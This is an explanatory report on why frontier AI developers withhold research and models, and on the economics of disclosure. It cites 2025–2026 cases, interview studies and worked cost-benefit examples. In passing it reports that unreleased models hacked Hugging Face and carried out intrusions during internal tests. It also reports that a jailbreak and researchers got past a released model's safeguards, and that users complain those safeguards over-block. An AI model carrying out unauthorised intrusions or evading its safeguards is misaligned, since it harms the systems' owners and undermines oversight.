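# Withholding of AI research and capabilities: its costs to others and the mechanisms for disclosure

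## What AI developers withhold and what outsiders can see

Withholding means keeping research, a model, a test finding or a model's discovery from people outside the organisation that produced it, permanently or temporarily. It matters most at the frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies decide who gets their unpublished work. It could speed up other people's science or help a software firm repair its products, and some of it could help an attacker.

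Disclosure means sharing withheld work with outsiders, whether or not that includes the public. A company that shows a dangerous test result only to a regulator has disclosed it.

In economics, an externality is a gain or loss that a decision brings to people who had no part in it and that the decision-maker does not count. A spillover is a beneficial externality, in this case the benefit that one organisation's research brings to others who did not pay for it. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, produced an enormous spillover. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) gives an older example from chip design. IBM conceived the reduced instruction-set processor in 1975, saw no business use for it and set it aside. Researchers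 at Berkeley learned of the idea five years later and developed it with government money, and practically every smartphone now contains such a chip. Had the idea stayed inside IBM, people outside the company would have missed its benefits without knowing it.

### Four kinds of withheld work

Methods are the training techniques, data recipes and experimental results that a researcher could use to build a better model. Developers publish little of this. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the document of test results that a developer issues with a model. According to the summary *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic disclosed only that the training data was a proprietary mix of public internet text, other datasets and synthetic data, which is too little for anyone to repeat the training.

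A developer can withhold a model's weights (the numbers set in training, which let anyone with a copy run the model) while still selling use of it. Most frontier models are sold this way. A developer can also keep outsiders from using a model at all. Anthropic disclosed one such model, which it called Model 2, in its *Risk Report* (2026) in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and Anthropic had no current plans to release it. One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to take a middle course, keeping their large base models and selling cheaper ones distilled from them, meaning smaller models that learn to imitate the large one.

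Test findings include hazard evidence (verifiable findings that a model can do something dangerous) and a company's knowledge of its own safety failures. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal software flag at Anthropic switched off the filters that should have stopped its models from giving out dangerous biological information. The lapse affected about 50,000 outside contractors and some 133 million exchanges, according to Lü Qian's *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The public learned of it on 14 August, in a part of the risk report that most of the press passed over, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic could not have disclosed the fault before noticing it, and its ordinary monitoring missed it for nearly a year because the same flag had switched off logging.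 The four months between the end of the lapse and its publication are therefore a better measure of the delay than the whole period since May 2025. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of misuse.

Discoveries are what models find, such as proofs, software flaws and perhaps one day drugs. Mills (2026) noted in *AI employees sound alarm* that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mathematicians outside the company could not build on the results until OpenAI published them in October 2026, which it did without releasing the model. A company can also sell a model while withholding what its own copy has found.

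### Permanent secrecy, delay and restricted access

AI developers ordinarily release their models after a delay. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that every model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months inside its company before release. They approve of this because the company uses the time for safety testing and refinement. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra, saying it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It has since released the model.

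Permanent secrecy is harder to recognise because outsiders cannot tell it from a long delay. Anthropic has said it has no current plans to release Model 2, which leaves it free to do so later. A model kept internal until a better one replaces it has in effect been kept secret permanently, whatever its developer intended. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that a growing number of the most capable systems would only ever be used internally.

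Under restricted access, a developer lets only selected outsiders use a model. Anthropic initially released Claude Mythos Preview this way. Anthropic had never before issued a system card for a model that most of its customers could not use. Developers can also restrict who reads a document. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview but let its technical employees read the redacted passages. It also promised to show them to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

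A developer can therefore keep different parts of the same model secret to different degrees. Anthropic kept the training recipe for Mythos Preview secret, published most of the test findings and let a limited group use the model. A complaint that a company is "closed" is too vague to act on unless it specifies the kind of work and the degree of secrecy.

### From open publication to secrecy, 2019 to 2024

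In the 2010s, large technology companies hired academics away from universities partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Researchers who stayed at universities could then read their papers.

AI developers withheld models before they withheld details of how they made them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2, published a paper and a small version, and held back the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full model that November. In 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but let outsiders use the model only through its own servers. From March 2023 any paying subscriber could use GPT-4, while OpenAI's technical report on it left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method.

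Albergotti found that by February 2024 some leading companies were asking staff to stop publishing papers altogether. Google had shared little about the inner workings of Gemini. Anthropic committed to publishing all its safety research but withheld its capability findings for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception and gave almost anyone the weights of its Llama models. This evidence comes from interviews, and a count of papers might have missed the change. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that big companies still published a great deal, but less of it was about how their most advanced models worked.

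### The position in late 2026

In 2024 outsiders could use the best models without knowing how they worked. By late 2026 some of the best models were unavailable to outsiders, though their developers used them internally. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Stix and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as covering only systems available exclusively to the organisation that develops them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, safety testing or generating training data. The broader definition fits the facts better, because Anthropic's staff rely heavily on Mythos 5, which outsiders can use, as well as on Model 2.

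More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios, in a story published on 24 November 2026, that the companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Others favoured keeping the strongest models internal and giving outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics.

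Neither company's spokesperson disputed that stronger models exist. OpenAI's said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and recent events show that unreleased models can harm outsiders. Unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased model also carried out one of three intrusions by Anthropic's models during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

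In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small, and participants also named pressures toward public release, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting. If companies do keep such models internal, the effects will extend well beyond those models because, as Kwon and Casper (2026) stress in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, internal use shapes which public systems appear next and when.

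### How far ahead are the internal models?

Outsiders can measure some gaps in AI fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, scores models on a common index and found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 index points. This comparison is possible only for models that have been released. Estimates for unreleased models rely on whatever information becomes public.

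Model 2 is the best-documented case, though Anthropic's two measurements differ on how far it was ahead of Mythos 5. On the company's own version of Epoch's index, Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates this gap to about a month of progress but suspects that estimate is too low, since Anthropic may not have given a model for internal use the full range of general skills. On CoBench, a set of 449 real research and development problems from inside Anthropic, Model 2 solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

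If we treat each CoBench problem as an independent pass or fail, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so Mythos Preview's lead over its successor could be chance. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is nearly four standard errors and almost certainly real. But Anthropic wrote the test from its own problems, and no outsider can run it. The index figure has a wide error range, as Lü notes, and comes from an in-house variant of the index, so its 1.5 points should not be compared with Epoch AI's 8. CoBench is probably the more relevant measure of how fast Anthropic can improve its next model, though the index may be more relevant to a customer who wants to know what is not on sale.

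Announcements also come from interested parties. Lü read the disclosure of Model 2, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, as a signal to investors that the company still held the lead. A company worried about regulators would instead be tempted to play down its lead. The information also goes out of date quickly. The August report covered events only up to 15 July. Timing was a bigger problem for its predecessor, Anthropic's February report. That report's claims about automated research covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, according to a note in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By 24 February, an early version of the much stronger Mythos Preview was already in use inside the company. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, in part because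 a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

That date comes from the system card of 7 April, which puts six weeks between first internal use and announcement. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). The shorter interval does not necessarily mean the gap has shrunk, because six weeks of progress in 2026 may amount to more than six weeks in 2022, and most people still could not use Mythos Preview after the announcement. A system card normally comes out with its model, so it gives the size of a gap that is closing and no information about the next one.

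Leaks are more timely but less precise. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI. The number of models is weak evidence of how capable they are, since companies train many experimental versions; Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of these. The anonymous sources of November are better placed to judge, but Mills reports no scores from them, and employees who fear a model may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. In August Anthropic had called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement", but smaller than the leap from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies trained something much stronger in the following three months or whether the August and November descriptions reflect different people's choice of words.

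The most impressive evidence of what unreleased models can do comes from an Anthropic mathematician who used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. The proof establishes what that model could do at least once with an expert's help, but not how far the public models lag behind it. Nobody has reported giving the public models the same help and computing budget, and a model's results can improve greatly with more computing power. Companies also choose which results to show and leave their failures unpublished.

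The companies hold better evidence than outsiders can see. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report their internal models' scores on public tests of AI research skill, at each major update or every 90 days, along with the share of computing that goes to internal models. California's law SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of companies' assessments of risk from internal use, though it does not specify figures like these. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing some of the figures could do harm, since rivals who saw a company shift its computing towards internal use might speed up in response. They would therefore send the most sensitive figures only to regulators or auditors. The tests are also becoming less informative. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", so even an inspector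 with full access to a company's files would have to guess on some questions.

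## Why organisations withhold research and models

AI companies rarely have a single reason for keeping work back. Economists had explained the commercial reasons decades before the first language models.

### Protecting a lead

A company that publishes a training method gives it to its competitors for free. How much this costs the company depends on what else those competitors would need to profit from the method. The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that an innovator profits if it can stop others from copying its idea, or if it owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to turn the idea into a product people will buy. His main example was the British company EMI, which brought the CT scanner to the American market in 1973. Competitors copied the machine, and firms such as General Electric already had the hospital sales and service networks that EMI lacked. EMI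 had left the business by the eighth year.

Economists use the word appropriability for how far an organisation can keep the profit from its discoveries. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's argument to generative AI and conclude that patents add little to appropriability there. Much AI research comes close to an abstract idea, which cannot be patented under US law, and patent offices work more slowly than the field moves. Copyright protects the text of a program, but competitors can still write a new program that uses the same method. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) quotes Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company You.com, as saying that part of him finds patents "kind of silly". His company had still applied for one, and he thought patents could help to head off lawsuits and bring in licence fees.

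Secrecy works well for AI companies because they can keep a model's weights on their own servers and say nothing about its training data. Some knowledge is hard to copy even when nobody guards it, because experienced staff choose training settings by intuition built up through trial and error. Secrets are also hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge their value without seeing them, a problem known as Arrow's information paradox.

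Azoulay and colleagues doubt that secrecy will protect the leaders for long, because engineers change employers and take what they know with them. They expect longer-lasting protection from complementary assets, such as computing infrastructure, private training data and the information a company gains from its users. A firm with such assets can give some methods away and still keep an advantage. Nvidia, for instance, published code for training large language models, which encourages people to train them on Nvidia's chips.

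The companies with the most chips, data and users have become more secretive, although on this argument they should be the most relaxed about publishing. This is probably because these assets keep out newcomers but not other frontier developers, who have them too. Google had enormous computing power when it published the transformer in 2017, but so did Microsoft, which later supplied computing power to OpenAI. A better training method is one of the few advantages that companies this well equipped can still have over each other.

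### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The best-documented case of a company withholding research to protect its competitive edge is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

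The seven people were well placed to know the rules that governed their own work, though they are a small part of the lab and former employees may hold grudges. In the reply Nolan reports, DeepMind does not deny the embargo. Six months is a substantial delay, longer than the four-month gap that Epoch AI found between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. This is probably an overstatement, because the reported embargo applied to generative AI and might not have covered a paper on protein structure.

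Organisations may also withhold research to avoid embarrassment. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the scientists, DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, and also work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper on Gemini's poor results would teach a competitor little about how to build a better model, so embarrassment is a more likely reason for withholding it than competition. Embarrassment explains the decision about the OpenAI work less well, since that work would have embarrassed someone else, though Google may have worried that OpenAI's researchers would publish Gemini's flaws in return.

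Published work can also become evidence in court. Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for copying their works, and a list of training data would show them what to sue over. A paper describing a known danger could help an injured person prove that the company knew about it. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer that it not publish, but companies have little reason to admit this, so direct evidence of the motive is scarce.

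### Faster research and scarce chips

A strong model can help its developer build the next one. The developer can sell the model while using it this way, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, so the model's usefulness for research does not by itself justify withholding it. The developer has a reason to withhold the model when competitors would buy access and speed up their own research, or when chips are so scarce that serving customers leaves less computing power for its own researchers.

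A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested that computing that costs $100,000 might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. On those figures, a company should sell the computing to customers only if they would pay more than $1 million for it. The figures are hypothetical and don't account for a company's need for customers' money to buy chips.

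The shortage is well documented. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had models better than GPT-5, then its newest, but lacked the capacity to offer them, according to Fortune (2025). Altman was planning to spend heavily on data centres at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasise a shortage. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at the chip designer Nvidia, had less reason to exaggerate. He told Fortune (2026) in April that "we're all supply constrained" and that even his own teams could not get enough chips.

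A shortage of chips explains a high price or a slow launch better than it explains a refusal to sell access to a model. A company with too few chips can raise its price until demand falls to what it can serve. If it won't sell at any price, either its own use of the chips is worth more to it than any customer would pay, or it has some other motive.

### Fear of misuse

Developers also withhold models because outsiders might use them to do harm. For this reason, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding flaws in software. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, calls this a rational way to manage risk in dangerous fields, but warns that organisations without access could become less capable and less competitive than those with it.

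Anthropic's next release fits the motive of preventing misuse fairly well. In June the company put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, and kept the less restricted version, Mythos 5, for trusted partners. This separates the dangerous abilities from the rest, as a company that feared misuse would try to do. If Anthropic had wanted only to keep its best model from competitors, it would have had little reason to sell Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

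### The effort of writing up

Some work stays unpublished because nobody has time to write it up. Socher told Hemmadi that publishing papers makes sense for a start-up only once it is profitable, and that his own company was busy "shipping product". Commercial secrecy makes publishing more work. When the software company ServiceNow publishes, it replaces its proprietary datasets with public ones, which can mean rerunning experiments. At DeepMind, a paper must also pass the review. The intuition that Azoulay and colleagues describe is even harder to write down.

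The effort of writing up research matters most as a motive for withholding small improvements and failed experiments, which would save other researchers time but earn little credit. It cannot explain why a company omits the size of its main model from a technical report it is publishing anyway. This motive should weaken as models do more of the drafting.

### Government requests and orders

In June 2026 the US government twice kept a model from the public after its developer had decided to release it. On 12 June, days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal deployment too. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

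The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Sherwood News, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government acted after discussions with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, whose researchers said they had evaded some of Fable 5's restrictions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes it an unlikely source of a false alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but unlike the letter, its statement described the evidence.

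The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A group of government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, but Axios could not establish what the company had changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

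On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for about 20 partners that Washington had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI confirmed that the government had asked for the limit, but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. But when OpenAI agreed, a government order was still keeping its main competitor's best models off the market, and OpenAI could reasonably have feared the same treatment if it refused.

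The government has since made early access more regular but not more open. An executive order in June told federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily show officials a powerful model for up to 30 days before wider release. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered, or whether a participating company could also show its model to a foreign government.

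### What pushes companies towards release

The strongest pressure to release models is financial. Training and running them costs more than most developers can pay from savings, and investors want sales to grow. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that AI labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that holding a model back is expensive while competitors are selling theirs. A developer may also earn more by selling access to firms in fields such as insurance or crop breeding, because it has few people who know those fields well enough to find the best uses of a model.

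Publishing also makes a company's claims more credible, because outsiders can check the work. Nicolas Chapados, ServiceNow's vice-president of research, told Hemmadi that his group helps prove to potential customers and recruits that the company is serious about AI. A large company that has fallen behind may even give away what its competitors sell. Azoulay and colleagues called such a company a "rogue" technology giant and thought Meta might be one, though they doubted it would stay open under competitive pressure.

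The need to recruit should also give organisations a reason to be open, because researchers build their reputations on published work. Nolan's figures from the data company Zeki seem to support this in DeepMind's case. In mid-2023 the lab hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In 2022–23 it made 49% of all such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

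Where people went after leaving weakens that explanation. Over the past year 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the methods behind its best models. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers, low morale and shares in companies that had yet to go public. An employer probably loses recruits through secrecy only if other employers are more open. Once all the leading companies restrict publication, a researcher who wants to publish must give up the pay and computing power they offer, and few seem willing to.

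### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues asked researchers how they expected these pressures to balance out for models capable of AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. They found some interviewees through papers and conference workshops, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. The first author read the transcripts and noted which arguments came up in each.

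| Argument | Points towards | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a competitive advantage | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security and stopping capabilities from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Financial pressure | Public deployment | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public deployment | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Public deployment | 6 |
| Value of customers in specialised fields | Public deployment | 4 |
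| Secrets will get out anyway | Public deployment | 3 |

Each number is a count of transcripts in which an argument came up, and one person could raise arguments on both sides. The sample was small and a single reader sorted the arguments, so the difference between 12 and 10 is not meaningful. The people who accepted may also have thought more about the subject than the 157 who did not take part. The study is better evidence of which arguments insiders find plausible than of how common each view is.

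Two of the study's headline figures concern different questions. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. The lower figure, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, is about the narrower question of whether companies would publicly deploy models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Six of those 20 gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

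The participants who mentioned government mostly expected it to work against secrecy. One thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a model to itself, and others expected official testing and compulsory access for government agencies. Within a year officials were getting early access to new models, but the government had also used its power to keep two companies' models from the public.

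### Telling the motives apart

A company's stated reason for withholding is hard to check because withholding often serves both safety and profit. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cited both the competitive landscape and safety as reasons for omitting details of the model. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, holds back training data and some performance improvements "for both business and safety reasons", in Hemmadi's words. The security category used by Field and colleagues combines the worry that outsiders will use a model irresponsibly with the worry that competitors will copy it through distillation. In its announcement of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it was limiting access in different ways because the government had asked for the preview, the company was unsure how far people could misuse the model's cyber skills, and it lacked the capacity to offer a faster version to everyone.

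A company's motive for withholding work is easier to infer when different motives would lead to different decisions. A method for making models safer helps competitors and endangers almost nobody, so a company worried mainly about harm would publish it, while one worried mainly about its lead might not. Similarly, a cautious company would keep a dangerous finding from the public but tell the people who could fix the problem, whereas an embarrassed one would tell nobody. By this standard, the papers on Gemini's weak results look like a case of embarrassment, unless DeepMind shared the findings privately.

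The timing of a model's release can also indicate why a company withheld it. A company that feared misuse is likely to release the model once its safeguards hold up or once defenders have repaired the flaws that the model can find. A company that was short of chips is likely to release it when new data centres open. If the release follows a competitor's launch of an equally strong model, the timing is weak evidence of motive, because the launch removes both the commercial lead and much of the danger that withholding could prevent.

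A safety reason is easier to believe when acting on it costs the company money. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and says this "carries real costs for us with customers". Many users have also complained that Fable's safeguards block too much. Withholding a model that would have lost money anyway is not evidence of caution. If a company says the model itself may behave dangerously, it should also restrict its own staff's use, since a model can do damage from inside the company.

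Companies could make their reasons easier to check by stating, before a model is finished, which test results would lead them to withhold it. OpenAI has published a threshold for critical cyber capabilities and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not cross it. OpenAI still released Sol first as a limited preview. Because the government made its request before the launch, outsiders cannot tell how widely OpenAI would have released the model had it decided alone.

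## How private and social gains from disclosure differ

A company deciding whether to publish its research weighs its own gains against its own losses. In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson explained why this leads private firms to pay for too little basic science. A scientific result is often useful in industries outside its sponsor's business, so the sponsor cannot charge for most of the benefit. Nelson expected firms with many lines of business to pay for more basic science than others, because they are more likely to have a use for unexpected results. Google is such a firm, and it could use the transformer in search and translation even after publishing it.

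Kenneth Arrow generalised the argument in 1962. One person's use of knowledge leaves no less for others, so the ideal price of existing knowledge is close to zero. At that price, nobody would profit from producing it. A firm can earn a return by keeping others out through a patent or secrecy, but the better it succeeds, the fewer people use what it found.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, apply Arrow's argument to large language models. In their model, a firm restricts access until the extra profit from restricting it further no longer makes up for the loss of future users, technology and reputation. The firm ignores the benefits to others, so it restricts access more than a social planner would. The paper also scores real models on an index of how far each serves as a public good, and OpenAI's score falls from 0.86 for GPT-2 to 0.37 for GPT-4. The index is poor evidence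 of how much society loses, because it counts downloads as a benefit and nobody can download a closed model.

### The disclosure test

The disclosure test compares a developer's gain from disclosing with society's. A developer that discloses gains r, such as reputation and recruits, and loses l, such as staff time and sales that go to rivals. Everyone else gains s, which includes anything that rivals take from the developer, and disclosure causes harm h through misuse or a faster race. The developer discloses if r is at least l. Society gains if r − l + s − h is positive.

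Suppose a developer finds a cheaper way to train models. Publishing the method would bring it $15 million in benefits and cost it $60 million, of which $50 million is profit lost to rivals and $10 million is the cost of writing and reviewing the paper. Others would gain the $50 million in profit and save $60 million they would otherwise have spent finding the method themselves, for a total of $110 million. Publication would also cause $20 million in harm.

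| | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain, r | 15 | 15 |
| Developer's loss, l | −60 | −60 |
| Others' gain, s | not counted | 110 |
| Harm, h | not counted | −20 |
| Result | −45 | 45 |

The developer withholds the method because publishing it would mean a loss of 45, although society would gain 45. The 50 in profit cancels out of society's total because rivals gain exactly what the developer loses. Publication is worthwhile for society because it saves rivals 60 in duplicated work. If the rivals had never meant to look for the method and nobody else had a use for it, s would be only 50, and publication would leave society 15 worse off.

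If the other figures stay the same, withholding is right when h exceeds 65. Even an unlikely disaster can raise h to that level, since a 1% chance of harm worth 6,500 is an expected harm of 65. Whether withholding is right also depends on who would receive the work. A developer that shows a dangerous test result only to a regulator keeps both l and h small, but s will also be small unless the regulator acts on the result.

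Developers can also disclose too much. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus some share of the harm that its release causes. Suppose releasing a model would bring its developer 40, cost it 10, give others 10 and do harm worth 70. If the developer bears none of the harm, it gains 30 by releasing the model, while society loses 30. The developer would hold back only if it had to bear more than about 43% of the harm, for example through lawsuits.

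### What compulsion costs

A government could respond to the first example by requiring publication. But the figures so far apply only once the discovery has been made, and a developer may not fund the research if it expects to have to publish the results.

Suppose the training method is worth 100 to the developer as a secret but only 55 if disclosure is forced. The developer would still go ahead with a project that costs 50, and society would benefit from the publication. But it would not go ahead with a project that costs 60, which would have made a profit of 40 under secrecy. Rivals would then have no method to copy, and the developer's own customers would also lose the benefit.

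Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on what projects cost. Assume that a secret project is worth 100 to both its developer and society, which makes a published one worth 145 to society. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the rule raises the average gain per possible project from 50 to about 65, because more than half of the projects still go ahead and each is worth more. If costs are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the average gain falls from 25 to about 9. Compulsory disclosure therefore does the least damage to work that a company would do anyway, such as testing a model before selling it, and the most damage to long, expensive research with an uncertain outcome.

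A company whose rivals must also publish receives their findings whether or not it does any research of its own. Those findings therefore don't raise what it can earn from a discovery, which is still the 55. They make its next project more profitable only if they make its own research cheaper, which in a field like AI they often would.

The best recent evidence on forced disclosure comes from medical devices. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended an exemption that had let some makers keep reports of malfunctions and injuries out of public view, and released 6 million of them. Kao and Cunningham (2026) found in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%, mostly because firms reacted to what they learned about competitors' products, rather than because they lost their own secrets as in the example above. Some firms may have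 dropped ideas that the reports showed to be dangerous, and that part of the decline would be a benefit. The reports described failures, not methods, so the figure is at best a rough guide to what would happen if AI companies had to publish their training techniques.

Reducing research can even be a purpose of disclosure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models several laboratories that race for a prize while their research adds to a danger they all share. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each has an equal chance of the prize however much research it does. Each laboratory's work also moves everyone closer to the danger, so each takes the whole danger into account. In the paper's example with three laboratories, the share of effort going into research would be 0.33% if a policy removed only the contest. Full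 publication would lower it to 0.06%, the level the laboratories would choose if they coordinated. Shares this small suggest that the example assumes a very serious danger. The result also requires every laboratory to publish immediately, but the model applies the rule only to domestic laboratories, so a foreign laboratory that read their findings and published nothing would still be racing.

### Research that builds on earlier research

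The test treats s as one number, but much of a method's value lies in the later work it makes possible. In 1991 the economist Suzanne Scotchmer described the problem this creates for patent law. The first inventor should receive some of the profit from later inventions because they could not exist without the first, but this leaves less for the later inventors, who need enough profit to cover their own costs.

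Suppose a first discovery costs 50 and is worth 20 by itself, but it allows another company to build a product worth 100 at a cost of 60. Together the two projects gain 10. The first company needs at least 30 from the second to break even, and the second can afford to pay up to 40, so a licence fee of 35 would make both projects profitable. If they negotiate only after the second company has spent its 60, the first can demand nearly all of the 100, and a second company that foresees this won't start. Scotchmer therefore saw advantages in agreements made before the later inventor invests.

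Secrecy makes an early licensing agreement unlikely, because a company can't ask for a licence to a method it has never heard of. Patents also protect AI methods poorly, so AI companies have little to license. The leading developers build on one another's work, which gives them a reason to pool research, but each would do best by reading the others' results and keeping its own secret.

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study a company that makes a useful breakthrough partway through a race. Their example is messenger RNA technology, which sped up the development of some COVID-19 vaccines. The company can patent the breakthrough and license it to its rival, which speeds up the race for both, or it can conceal it. The rival learns from a patent that it is behind, and can then change its plans and hold out for a lower fee. In their model, companies share breakthroughs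 when the prize for winning is moderate. They conceal them when the prize is very large and the law also protects a rival that had secretly made the same discovery earlier. AI companies are racing for a very large prize, so the model gives little reason to expect them to share interim results through licensing.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

Companies might disclose without any law if silence made them look bad. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 how this could happen, through a process economists call unravelling. In a simple example, companies have safety scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and customers value each company at its expected score. If no company publishes its score, customers assume an average of 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then assume that the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 publish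 too. This continues until only the company with the worst score has no reason to publish.

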